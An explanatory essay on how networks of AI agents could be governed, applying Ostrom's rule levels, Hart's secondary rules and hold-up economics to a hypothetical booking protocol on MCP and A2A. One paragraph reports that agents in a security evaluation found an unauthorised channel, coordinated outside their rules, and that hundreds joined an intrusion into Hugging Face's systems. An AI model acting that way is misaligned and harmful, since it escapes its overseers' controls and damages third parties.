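# Governing the rules of networks of AI agents: institutions, protocols and the power to amend them

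## Agents, protocols and the three levels of rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling tools or contacting other systems, with limited human direction. Agents run by different companies increasingly deal with one another. For example, one looks for a flight, a second sells the ticket and a third reserves a hotel room. Governing such a network means making, applying, interpreting and changing the rules its participants share. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) defines governance in nearly these terms for human groups. The guide covers the school of research that Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded at Indiana University, and writers on agent networks take much of their vocabulary from that school.

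Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. It can be hard to tell the agent's decisions from the operator's. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) consider the trading programs on financial exchanges. These programs interact at great scale under strict rules, each for its own firm's profit, but they carry out strategies that the firms wrote in advance. Lee and colleagues therefore call the exchange a society of firms, not of agents. They also don't count a team of agents that plan, write and review one piece of software as an agent society, because its members have separate roles but a single goal. Governance is harder when an agent chooses its own steps on behalf of a firm whose interests may conflict with those of the firm it deals with.

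### A travel booking under a shared protocol

A protocol is a published specification of the messages and procedures that systems must use to work together. Without one, each pair of firms would have to agree on its own way of exchanging requests. Lee and colleagues argue that agents on the open internet with no common protocol, norms or way to settle disputes do not form a society, however often they interact.

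Two protocols in use in 2026 do different jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A small program called an MCP server connects to a database, calendar or other service and provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its required inputs. The software around the agent fetches the list, the agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and sends back the result.

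The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects one agent to another. An operator publishes an agent card, a short file that lists its agent's web address, skills and login method. A second agent reads the card and sends a message that opens a task. The first agent then reports whether the task is under way, needs more information, has failed or is complete, and returns the result. Neither agent has to show the other its memory, tools or underlying model. Open-source foundations now host both protocols.

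MCP and A2A leave commercial terms to the parties. Suppose about a hundred travel firms have agreed on a booking protocol that uses A2A for its messages and adds terms of trade. A traveller asks the agent of firm A, a travel agency, to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel. Firm A's agent reads the agent cards of firm B, which sells flights, and firm C, which sells hotel rooms. It asks both for offers and confirms the bookings. Firm B's agent uses MCP to look up free seats in firm B's database. A week later, firm B cancels the flight. Under the booking protocol, a seller that cancels must refund the buyer within fourteen days.

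### Institutions, and the organisations that run them

Firm A is now waiting for its money, and the protocol's text alone does not ensure payment. Firm A relies on an institution, which is a set of rules for what participants may, must or must not do, together with the means of upholding them. The economist Douglass North gave the best-known account of institutions in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), which described them as "humanly devised constraints". Some constraints are formal, such as laws and constitutions, and others are informal, such as norms and conventions. North also counted the way they are enforced as part of the institution. In the booking network, the fourteen-day clause is a formal constraint, while a habit among sellers of refunding small sums at once would be an informal one. The protocol's steward, the body with formal authority over its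 text, might enforce the rules. It could remove a seller that never pays from the registry where agents find one another.

Such machinery matters most among strangers. *Institutions* (North, 1991) uses game theory to argue that self-interested people will usually cooperate if they expect to meet again, know how the other side behaved before and are few in number. Cooperation is hard to sustain in one-off dealings among many players who know little of each other. Long-distance merchants faced those conditions, and North lists what developed in response: standard weights and measures, notaries, consuls, merchant courts, and bodies that could shut out a trader who broke an agreement. Firm A's agent is in much the same position. It works in a network with dozens of sellers and may deal with firm B's agent only once, with no record of earlier trades.

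The rules may not be good for everyone because, in North's account, those with the bargaining power to create formal rules usually do so to serve their own interests. If a few large sellers drafted the booking protocol, that might explain why the refund period is fourteen days rather than two.

McGinnis describes a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom devised in 1995 to distinguish rules from weaker statements. A full rule has five parts: whom it applies to; whether they may, must or must not act; the action; the conditions; and the penalty for failing to comply, which someone is responsible for imposing. The refund duty has all five if it reads, "A seller must return the buyer's payment within fourteen days of cancelling, or the steward will suspend the seller's listing." Without the penalty it is a norm, and without the "must" as well it only describes what sellers tend to do.

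*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), a study of how people manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, focuses on working rules, the ones that participants actually use, monitor and enforce, and that everyone knows the others know. By this standard, a protocol's format rule is a working rule, because the receiving software rejects any message in the wrong format. A refund clause in the same protocol is not a working rule if nobody checks it, even if the protocol states a penalty for breaking it.

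Agents can also develop working practices that nobody wrote down. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to work in isolation. They coordinated in ways the evaluation's formal rules had not provided for, finding an unauthorised channel, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, dividing tasks and developing shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

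North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, a survey of rule systems that computer scientists built for software agents well before today's language models, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues write that the institution concerns what can be done and the organisation concerns who does it. The refund rules and their enforcement belong to the institution. The steward is an organisation, with staff, a budget and interests of its own, and so are firms A, B and C. Not everyone uses the terms this way, and Fornara and colleagues mention that Herbert Simon took institutions to be organisations. They also concede that people who build such systems tend to treat the rules, the computers that apply them and the firm that owns the computers as one thing. That habit hides a question of power, because a steward can rewrite the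 rules and stay in place, and a new steward can take over without any change to the rules.

The institution can set rules for what an agent does, but it also cannot control how the agent decides. Fornara and colleagues assume an open system, where the agents that will join and their goals are not known in advance, their decision-making cannot be controlled, and their compliance cannot be taken for granted. The booking protocol can fix what firm B's agent must send and what firm B must pay, but it cannot make the agent decide to pay.

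### Operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules

Economists often take the rules as given and study how people act within them. Ostrom objected that farmers who share a canal decide how much water to draw, but also meet to change the rules for drawing it, and sometimes to change who has a say at those meetings. She therefore distinguished three levels of rules.

Operational rules govern everyday actions: who may take water and when, who watches the others, and what happens to a farmer who takes too much. Collective-choice rules govern how people make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules govern who may make collective-choice rules and how those rules change.

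The booking protocol has rules at every level. Its message format, which requires each request to carry a flight number, a price and a currency, is operational, and so is the refund duty. Suppose buyers want to cut the refund period from fourteen days to seven. A member firm sends a proposal to the steward, all members have sixty days to comment, and the change passes if two thirds of them vote for it. That procedure is a collective-choice rule. The protocol's charter allows only the steward's board to alter the procedure and specifies who elects the board. These provisions are constitutional. A rule's level depends on what the rule regulates, not on how much money is at stake or where the rule appears in the document. The refund duty is operational even if it matters more to firm A than anything in the charter.

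Ostrom observed that people change the rules at one level under deeper rules that stay fixed for the time being. A sports league, for example, may revise the rules of play between seasons without changing its own statutes. She also observed that deeper rules are usually harder to change, which lets participants form stable expectations. The booking network would be an exception if the steward's board could rewrite the charter by simple majority in an afternoon, because its constitutional rules would then be easier to change than its refund period.

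Ostrom calls any setting where people make such choices an arena, whether formal or informal, and her examples range from national legislatures to the local coffeehouse. Several arenas can affect the same operational rule. For example, a consumer statute on refunds would bind firm B however the members voted. A participant with no part in any arena lives in what Ostrom calls a "single-tier world", where it can only choose a strategy within rules that others set. A small hotel that joins the booking protocol without a vote is in that position.

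Participants who lose at one level may try another, a move that McGinnis lists as level-shifting. If sellers lose the vote on the seven-day refund, they can leave the refund clause as it is and campaign for a board that will raise the threshold from two thirds to three quarters before the next proposal comes up.

Writers on software platforms use "constitutional" more broadly than Ostrom does. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) applies the three levels to Wikipedia, where operational rules cover how to edit, collective rules cover how to resolve conflicts, and constitutional rules cover how to change policy. Its constitutional layer is whatever defines how a system changes itself and who takes part. Under Ostrom's stricter division, a procedure for changing an editing rule is a collective-choice rule, and only the rules about that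 procedure are constitutional. The stricter division is more useful for agent protocols, because the firms that vote on a clause and the people who can change the voting procedure may be different groups. Frey and colleagues also warn, based on their cases, that a system without a formal process of change will either stay frozen or drift through informal changes until its written rules no longer describe it. This warning holds under either definition.

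### Hart's rules about rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a similar structure by imagining a community with only primary rules, which require or forbid actions. He found three defects. Nothing would settle disagreements about whether something was a rule. The community could not change its rules deliberately and would have to wait for habits to shift. And nobody would have the authority to decide whether someone had broken a rule.

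Hart's secondary rules are rules about rules, and each kind fixes one defect. A rule of recognition identifies which rules are valid. Rules of change empower someone to make new rules and repeal old ones. Rules of adjudication empower someone to decide whether a rule has been broken. The booking network needs all three. If one version of the protocol in circulation has a fourteen-day refund period and another has a seven-day period, firms A and B must know which version is in force. If firm B claims that a storm excuses it from paying, someone has to decide whether it does.

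| Rule in the booking protocol | Level | Hart's kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a booking message must contain | Operational | Closer to a power-conferring rule than to a duty |
| A seller that cancels must refund within fourteen days | Operational | Primary rule |
| Members change the refund duty by a two-thirds vote | Collective-choice | Rule of change |
| Only the steward's board may alter that voting procedure | Constitutional | Rule of change |
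| A panel decides whether firm B owes a refund | Collective-choice | Rule of adjudication |
| The text on the steward's website is the valid one | Constitutional | Rule of recognition |

Hart and Ostrom agree on the main point, that rules about conduct differ in kind from rules about rules, but they disagree on details. Hart puts every rule of change in one class, while Ostrom separates the power to change the refund duty from the power to change how such changes are made. Hart also gives adjudication its own class, while Ostrom places it at both the collective-choice and constitutional levels. The message format fits Hart's primary rules badly because it imposes no duty. Hart observed that some rules only tell people how to bring about a legal result. For example, a will without witnesses is invalid, but making one is not an offence. Similarly, a booking request without a price breaks no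 duty but does not result in a booking.

In Ostrom's scheme, every set of rules sits inside another set that defines how to change it, so the series seems to have no end. Ostrom's method is to hold the deeper rules fixed while studying the level above. Hart argued that the series actually ends at the rule of recognition, which exists because officials use it, not because a further rule makes it valid. Similarly, in the booking network, the firms' engineers build their software to the text that the steward publishes. The charter may declare that text binding, but the declaration has force only as long as the engineers keep building to it.

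### How software participants differ from people

Ostrom wrote about farmers who knew their neighbours, and Hart wrote about human officials. Törnberg argues that human institutions rely on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity, and that autonomous agents weaken all three because their operators can copy, replace or reconfigure them.

If the steward bars firm B's agent for failing to pay refunds, firm B can start an identical copy under a new name within minutes, and the copy has a clean record. Firm B can also keep the name and install a different model underneath, which makes a good record a poor guide to how the agent will handle the next booking. Either way, firm A loses the knowledge of past conduct that North counted among the conditions for cooperation. Companies can do the same by dissolving and registering again, but that takes time and money, while copying an agent costs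 almost nothing. Copying would also distort any vote that gave each agent one vote.

Speed is another difference. Törnberg notes that in scientific publishing, agents can produce claims at scale without matching growth in reliable scrutiny. In the booking network, an agent that misread the cancellation clause could sell and cancel thousands of tickets before the steward's panel opened the first complaint. A sixty-day comment period would be a very long time to leave a faulty clause in force.

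Agents that look separate may also run on the same underlying model. If firms A, B and C all license that model and it misreads the clause, their agents will probably make the same mistake. Törnberg concludes that agreement among several agents may provide little independent evidence. If a buyer's agent shares a model with the seller's, its check of the seller's refund calculation is a weaker safeguard than a check by a second accountant would be.

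Törnberg's remedy is to hold identifiable human or organisational operators accountable, and to record what each agent did and which model it ran on. The steward would then suspend firm B, not just its agent, and firm B would gain nothing from a fresh copy of the agent unless it could also enrol under another company's name. MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, likewise holds persistent operators accountable and records the model behind each contribution. Törnberg presents it as an illustration, not a tested result, and considers how agents will respond to such rules an open empirical question.

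## Why control over future changes matters, and how exit limits it

Suppose a storm closes Lisbon airport. Firm B postpones its flight by three days instead of cancelling it, and the traveller no longer wants the seat. The booking protocol requires a refund when a seller cancels, but its drafters never considered a long delay. Firms A and B can both read the clause carefully and still disagree about the refund. Somebody has to decide, and whoever does will probably decide the next unforeseen case too. That power is valuable, and firms that expect to suffer from it may refuse to join the network.

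### Why no rulebook covers every case

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every situation that could arise. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes real contracts as "poorly worded, ambiguous" and says they leave out important matters. Even long contracts have these problems. Hart and two co-authors studied the contracts under which American governments pay private companies to run prisons. These cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in some detail, but largely leave open how guards may use force and how well qualified they must be. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking the contract.

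Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons for such gaps from law and economics, and most of them apply to the booking protocol. Drafters may fail to imagine a situation, or may decide that writing a clause for it would take too much effort. They may leave out a duty because no outsider could check it, such as a seller's duty to try hard to avoid cancelling. They may expect to know more later and leave a question to a future negotiation or to the steward's panel. A party may also keep quiet on purpose. If firm B knows that storms often delay its Lisbon route, it gains nothing by raising the subject while the members draft the refund clause.

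More rules can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of them measurable. Teachers who earn more when test scores rise may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be the better contract. Similarly, if the steward ranked sellers by how quickly they paid refunds, sellers might pay quickly but stop helping stranded travellers find another flight.

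In *Norms, institutions, and digital veils of uncertainty*, Alston (2024) argues that outside shocks and human behaviour will expose gaps in the rules in a network's software, even though those rules are unusually complete. A program produces some result for every input it accepts, but that result may be one that nobody wanted. Alston adds that formal rules must specify conduct and penalties in advance, while people can apply shared norms to situations that nobody foresaw.

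Agents may be poor at using such norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room with a person whose contract pays only for the same task. If a vase is in the way, the robot ignores it, but the person walks round it. Her contract never mentions vases, but she knows that an employer or a court would hold her responsible for breaking it, and that she would feel guilty. Two human clerks might likewise settle the delayed flight by the custom of the trade, whereas firm B's agent might refuse any refund that the clause does not plainly require. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open how agents should be designed to fill gaps in their instructions and when they should defer to people.

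### Residual control and hold-up

In 1983, Hart and the economist Sanford Grossman were trying to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. They realised that an incomplete contract raises a question: "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" They called this right residual control. They argued that owning a physical asset, such as a mine, means holding this right, because the owner decides every use that no contract has fixed. The booking protocol's steward has a similar right over the protocol's text. It decides what the next version will require, within whatever limits the charter sets.

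Hart illustrates the value of the right with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long-term contract for coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal. Economists call it hold-up when one side has made an investment that is worth much less without the other, and the other uses that dependence to demand better terms.

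The owner of Hart's plant cannot foresee the problem with the ash, but can foresee that some such problem will arise. The owner may therefore build the plant at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year. In the models that Grossman, Hart and John Moore built, the harm comes from decisions made before the dispute. The two sides bargain efficiently once it arises, but by then the owner has already invested too little for fear of how the bargain would turn out.

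Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how the dependence develops. An investment is specific when its owner cannot move it to another use or partner without losing value. Many suppliers may bid for a contract, but once the winner and the buyer have made specific investments, each has few realistic alternatives. Some of the dependence builds up unnoticed, as staff learn one partner's ways. Firm A could have picked any booking protocol before it wrote any code, but afterwards its software, tests and engineers' habits all fit one. Williamson argues that most people keep their promises most of the time, but that some may exploit such a position when an unforeseen event raises the stakes.

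### A worked case

Suppose using the booking protocol is worth 100 to firm A, in thousands of euros. Adapting its agents costs 60, which it cannot recover, so firm A would gain 40 by adopting the protocol if the terms never changed. The best rival protocol is worth 80, but starting with it would also cost 80 and leave no gain. Moving to the rival later would cost 50, because some of the earlier work carries over.

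However, the steward can rewrite the terms after firm A has adapted its agents, for instance by raising the fee for a place in the registry. Firm A could then move to the rival, which would give it 80 minus 50, or 30. It will stay as long as staying leaves it at least that much, so the steward can take up to 70. Firm A would then have spent 60 and kept 30, a loss of 30. It foresees this loss and does not adopt, so neither side gets any of the 40 that adoption would have produced.

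In general, let *v* be the value of the protocol to the firm, *k* the cost of adapting to it, and *f* the fallback, what the firm would keep if it left after adapting. The steward can take *v* − *f*, which leaves the firm with *f*, so the firm adopts only if *f* is greater than *k*. This condition does not depend on *v*. Improving the protocol until it was worth 150 to firm A would not persuade firm A to join, because the steward could take the extra 50 as well.

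The calculation assumes that the steward can make a final offer that firm A must accept or reject. If the two sides instead split the disputed 70 equally, firm A keeps 65 and gains 5 by adopting. Firm A then loses most of its gain to hold-up but still joins the network.

The steward could also compensate firm A in advance. If it paid 35 towards firm A's adaptation and took 70 later, firm A would end up 5 ahead and the steward 35 ahead. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of markets where customers find it hard to switch, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) note that this can be efficient when nobody can write a contract about the future. They warn that in practice, bargains followed by high prices often distort how much customers buy and whether they switch. The pattern can also benefit the wrong firms, because the bargain goes to the early adopters whose choices decide which protocol wins,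 while a small hotel that joins because every airline is already there pays the high fees without having received the bargain.

The steward might also hold back to protect its reputation, since other firms that see firm A lose 70 will not want to be next. This protection weakens as the network grows. Farrell and Klemperer point out that the more customers a seller with one price for everyone already has, the more it cares about profiting from them and the less it cares about winning new ones. A steward with most of the travel trade on its registry has few new members left to attract.

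### Giving the control to someone else

The steward would do better if it could convince firm A that it will never take more than, say, 20, but a promise is unlikely to be enough. Williamson considers a company that buys one of its suppliers and promises to leave it alone except when stepping in would benefit both. He argues that the supplier cannot rely on this promise, because the new owner controls the accounts and can misrepresent events in its own favour. A steward that promised to rewrite the terms only for the common good would have the same problem, because it would be the judge of what the common good required.

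Hart's remedy is to transfer control. If the power plant buys the mine before it builds, it can order the mine's manager to dig cleaner coal and replace a manager who refuses. But the manager then needs permission to try her own ideas, and the plant's owner can demand part of the gain in return for agreeing, so she has less reason to look for improvements. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) credits Grossman and Hart with this explanation of the drawbacks of a purchase, which Williamson had attributed to bureaucracy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield state the resulting principle that, among decisions no contract can specify, control should go to the party whose decisions matter most to the joint profit.

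Buying the steward would not work well for a hundred travel firms, because an owner such as firm A could hold up firms B and C. Control can instead move to a foundation, like those that host MCP and A2A. A company that launched a protocol can transfer the text and trademark to a foundation whose charter stops any one company from changing the terms alone. If the transfer reassures firms like firm A, the company may earn more from a large network it does not control than from a small one it does. The transfer is also more convincing than a promise, because the company cannot simply take the protocol back.

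How convincing the foundation is depends on who appoints its board and technical committees, and on what the company keeps. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a choice, from real authority, the capacity to bring it about. If the company still employs most of the engineers who write the protocol's software, or runs the only large registry, the foundation's authority may be mostly formal. The support for using foundations this way is theoretical. Williamson counts more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, most of them favourable, but none could have examined foundations for agent protocols.

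Control can also change hands when something measurable goes wrong. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of contracts between technology start-ups and their investors. Many of these contracts gave the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and let the founder keep more control if the company did better. A protocol's charter could similarly pass the registry to the members if the steward let it fail for more than a set number of days.

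One objection would make control less important. Eric Maskin and Tirole showed that a contract could include a game that reveals facts no court can check. In Hart's version, the mine's manager states her cost of supplying the coal. The plant's owner can accept the figure or challenge it with a lower one. After a challenge, the manager pays a large fine to a third party, then chooses whether to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If she supplies it, she must have overstated her cost, since she would otherwise be selling at a loss, and the plant's owner receives the fine. If she refuses, the challenge was wrong, and the plant's owner pays a fine of the same size. She therefore tells the truth from the start to avoid the fine, and the contract can reward her correctly whoever owns the mine.

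Hart accepts the logic but knows of no contract that works this way, even though Maskin and Tirole published their paper in 1999. He concludes that people are not as rational as the theory requires. The lack of such contracts is weaker evidence about software agents, which could play through such a game in seconds. Their operators would still have to agree to the fines, however.

### Exit, voice and the installed base

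Firm A is safer if it can leave cheaply. Suppose the protocol's licence lets anyone copy the text and the software, so dissatisfied members could start a fork, a separate version under different rules. If the fork would be worth 90 to firm A and cost 10 to join, firm A's fallback rises from 30 to 80. The steward can then take only 20, and firm A adopts and gains 20. This works even if nobody creates the fork, as long as the steward believes the members could.

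In the economist Albert Hirschman's standard terms, a dissatisfied member can use exit, which means leaving, or voice, which means trying to change things from inside by complaint, argument or vote. A good exit option usually strengthens voice, because the steward has more reason to listen to a firm that can leave. But exit can weaken voice if the members who care most about a problem are the first to go. The small hotel with no vote in the booking network has little formal voice, so it depends on exit more than firm A does.

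Very easy exit can discourage the steward from maintaining the protocol. Suppose the steward must spend 30 per member to keep the protocol secure and up to date. If the threat of a fork limits it to collecting 20, it will not spend the money. Firm A will join only if its fallback is more than 60, and the steward can cover its costs only if that fallback is no more than 70. Any arrangement for this network would have to keep the fallback within that range or fund maintenance in some other way.

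The figure of 90 also assumes that the other firms switch too. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analysed products that are worth more to each user the more others use compatible ones. If a product's existing users, its installed base, can only switch gradually, the first to leave bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, so everyone may wait for others to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. The market may also move too readily to a new standard, stranding those who remain on the old one, which they call excess momentum. In the booking network, a travel agency would have no airlines to deal with if it were the first to join a fork or the last to stay on the old protocol.

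Suppose the fork's value to firm A falls in proportion to the share of its trading partners that move.

| Partners that move | Value of the fork | Firm A's fallback | Most the steward can take | Firm A's result if it adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 80 | 20 | gain of 20 |
| 80% | 72 | 62 | 38 | gain of 2 |
| 60% | 54 | 44 | 56 | loss of 16 |
| 40% | 36 | 30, from the rival protocol | 70 | loss of 30 |

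Firm A adopts only if it expects about 78% or more of its partners to follow a fork. If fewer than about 44% follow, the fork is worth less to Firm A than the rival protocol, so the right to fork gives it no protection. These thresholds depend on the invented figures, but any network whose value comes from its other members will have similar thresholds.

### Two blockchains that split

Blockchains provide real cases, because their software is open and their members have used the right to fork. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Some of these computers, called miners, group new transactions into blocks and earn a reward for each block they add to the ledger.

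In 2016 a company called Slock.it launched The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Within weeks somebody exploited a flaw in the program to take a quarter of the pooled money, worth millions of dollars. The program held withdrawals for a fixed period, so Ethereum's participants had time to argue about what to do. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, and other leading figures proposed to reverse the theft. Opponents replied that nobody should ever alter a completed block, since the next alteration might serve a worse purpose. The network split. Most users followed Buterin to the altered ledger, which kept the name Ethereum. The others continued with the unaltered ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the stolen money still exists.

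The DAO's program had produced a definite result, but most participants would not accept it. Alston, Law and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* that protocols cannot amend themselves or settle unforeseen conflicts, and that the burden usually falls on a few people. Everyone who ran Ethereum's software had residual control over it in theory, but in practice the founder's proposal shaped the choice.

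Bitcoin's dispute was about capacity. Each block could hold one megabyte, which allowed about seven transactions per second by one estimate, while the large card networks handled about two thousand. Larger blocks would have shortened the queue of transactions but required more storage and bandwidth, which might have driven out smaller miners and left fewer people to check the ledger. Miners also had money at stake, since users may pay higher fees when space is scarce. The supporters of larger blocks eventually left and formed Bitcoin Cash, whose blocks can hold 32 megabytes.

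Alston and colleagues explain why such disputes rarely end in a split. Nobody can force a miner or a user to install new software, and if enough miners refuse it, the change fails. But a miner who refuses while most others accept can no longer earn fees on the main network, and a user who refuses loses their trading partners. Participants therefore try to do what they expect the rest to do. A few core developers write most of the proposals, and other participants generally have to either follow them or organise an alternative large enough to survive.

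Alston and colleagues think the threat of a new competitor strongly restrains a dominant network. The two splits support this only in part. Both minorities benefited by keeping the rules they wanted, but their leaving did not change what the majority did. Alston and colleagues also report that in November 2021, Bitcoin and Ethereum made up more than 60% of the total market value of cryptocurrencies, although more than 13,000 were trading. They concede that users' attachment to large networks gives those networks more freedom to ignore complaints. The threat of a fork may have discouraged people from making worse proposals, but the record of splits would not show this.

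### A2A version 1.0 and the power to refuse

In 2026, operators of A2A agents had to decide whether to refuse an upgrade, which is a milder step than starting a fork. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers from September 2026, lists the changes that broke older software. The status for a task in progress changed from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and the command for sending a message changed from "message/send" to "SendMessage". The agent card used to give a single address and now gives an ordered list of ways to reach the agent. Messages no longer carry a label identifying each part, so receiving software has to recognise the parts another way.

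During the migration, many operators ran some agents on version 1.0 and others on version 0.3. Suppose firm A had upgraded and firm B had not. Firm A's agent asks firm B's agent about the Lisbon booking and receives the answer "working". Software written only for version 1.0 does not recognise that answer, so firm A's agent cannot tell whether the booking is fine.

The official software kits address this with a compatibility mode that lets an agent on version 1.0 also handle version 0.3. The project maintains six kits, one for each programming language it supports, but did not release them all at once. The JavaScript kit reached general release on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification froze, and the guide advises developers to plan around that gap. A firm with agents in several languages had to either keep both versions running or delay the agents whose kits were ready until the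 other kits were too.

Firm B could not have vetoed version 1.0 by staying on 0.3. It loses business unless its partners turn on the compatibility mode, and even if they do, everyone else has upgraded without needing its consent. Refusal becomes something like a veto only when the firms that refuse are so large that the others can't do without them. If airlines on version 0.3 sold half the seats in the network, travel agencies would have to keep supporting that version, and later changes would have to allow for it.

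Holding out against a change is in one respect easier with A2A than with a blockchain, because two firms that both prefer version 0.3 can go on using it with each other, while members of a blockchain need to agree on a single ledger. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Hart's finding that the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second. Here, a firm that can keep trading on the old terms has a much better fallback than one whose access ends on the day of the change. For most users of A2A, that fallback depends on how long the kits' maintainers keep the compatibility mode, so the maintainers have part of the residual control regardless of the foundation's charter.

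Version 1.0 is a mild test, because renaming a status message makes work for everyone without transferring money to anyone. A change that moved 70 from buyers to the steward would give firms a much stronger reason to refuse together.

### When the right to fork is worth little

When Ethereum and Bitcoin each split, the new network began with a copy of the entire ledger, so people who held coins before the split held coins on both networks afterwards and could use whichever they preferred. A fork of the booking protocol would start with much less, because the open licence would cover the text and the software but probably not the other things firm A needs to trade.

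The registry is the most obvious of these. If the steward runs it and does not let others copy it, the fork opens with no listings, and agents looking for a hotel will keep searching the old registry. Sellers may also lose their records. Firm C may have years of completed bookings without complaints, all certified by the steward, but on the fork it has no record, and buyers' agents that require one will skip it. An operator can take some parts of its identity to the fork, such as the A2A agent card it publishes at its own web address, but not a certificate that only the steward can issue or confirm.

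Such losses can make the right to fork useless even if the licence doesn't change. In the worked case, joining the fork cost firm A 10. If firm A also had to spend 50 on rebuilding its listing, credentials and record, the total cost would be 60, and the fork would leave it with 30 even if every partner moved. The rival protocol offers the same amount, so the steward could again take 70, and firm A would again stay away.

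Members who want a credible threat to fork therefore need more than an open licence. They could require the steward to publish the registry in a form that others can copy, and to issue credentials that anyone can check without its help. These measures would help protect firm A from the steward, but they would also weaken suspension, the steward's main means of enforcing refunds. Suppose the steward has suspended firm B for failing to pay refunds it owes firm A. A fork could copy the registry without the suspension and readmit firm B. If enough buyers used the fork, firm B would have little reason to pay.

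## How many must agree, and which rules should be hardest to change

A firm that cannot easily leave a network depends on the procedure for changing the network's rules. The central part of that procedure is the threshold, the share of members who must agree before a change takes effect. Changing the booking protocol's refund duty requires a two-thirds vote of its members, but the drafters could have chosen a bare majority or unanimity.

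### The two costs of a threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard analysis of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine one member choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. That member expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses from other people's actions, including group decisions that go against the member. Decision-making costs are the time and effort the member spends reaching agreement.

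External costs fall as the threshold rises. At the lowest threshold, any one member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a town where any resident may order street repairs and all property owners share the bill. A resident who orders repairs to his own street gets most of the benefit and pays little of the cost, so the town spends too much on roads. Even a commissioner with sole power over repairs would cost the average taxpayer less. Under unanimity, external costs fall to zero because every member can block any decision that would harm them.

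Decision-making costs rise with the number of members who must agree, most steeply near unanimity. If six of ten members must agree and one makes exorbitant demands, the others can seek another member's agreement instead. If all ten must agree, every member is needed, so each can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock include the value of agreements the group never reaches in these costs, and they think the total might approach infinity in a large group.

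The best threshold is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock, who set out this result in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, find no reason to single out simple majority. They see little difference between 51% and 49% unless one of the costs changes abruptly at the midpoint, and they leave it to defenders of majority rule to show that it does. One reason to think it does is that an evenly split group of ten can reverse its own decisions without anyone changing sides if five votes are enough, but not if six are required. With a five-vote threshold, five buyers can cut the refund period to seven days and five sellers can restore it to fourteen the next month.

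### A worked case with ten members

Buchanan and Tullock drew general curves and gave no formula. For an illustration, suppose a network has ten members and a change needs *k* votes. Let each member's external cost be (10 − *k*)² and its decision-making cost *dk*², where *d* measures how expensive bargaining is. The total is then

*T* = (10 − *k*)² + *dk*²

The total is lowest where raising the threshold slightly would reduce external cost by as much as it would increase bargaining cost. That happens when 2(10 − *k*) = 2*dk*, which gives *k* = 10/(1 + *d*).

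| Votes needed | External cost | Total if *d* = 1 | Total if *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 82 | 81.25 |
| 3 | 49 | 58 | 51.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 31.25 |
| 6 | 16 | 52 | 25 |
| 8 | 4 | 68 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 25 |

When *d* is 1, the best threshold is five votes. Requiring six to avoid contradictory decisions adds only 2 to the total. When bargaining is a quarter as burdensome, the best threshold is eight, and even unanimity gives a lower total than five votes.

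### Whether agents make high thresholds affordable

Agents can exchange drafts and counter-offers in seconds, so they can quickly find out what other members will accept. If that is the main difficulty in bargaining, *d* will probably fall, which supports using higher thresholds than human groups do. But faster messages do not reduce the gain from holding out when every member's vote is needed, and an agent that never tires may hold out longer than a person would. Bargaining may therefore become much easier when a change needs six votes out of ten, but hardly easier when it needs all ten.

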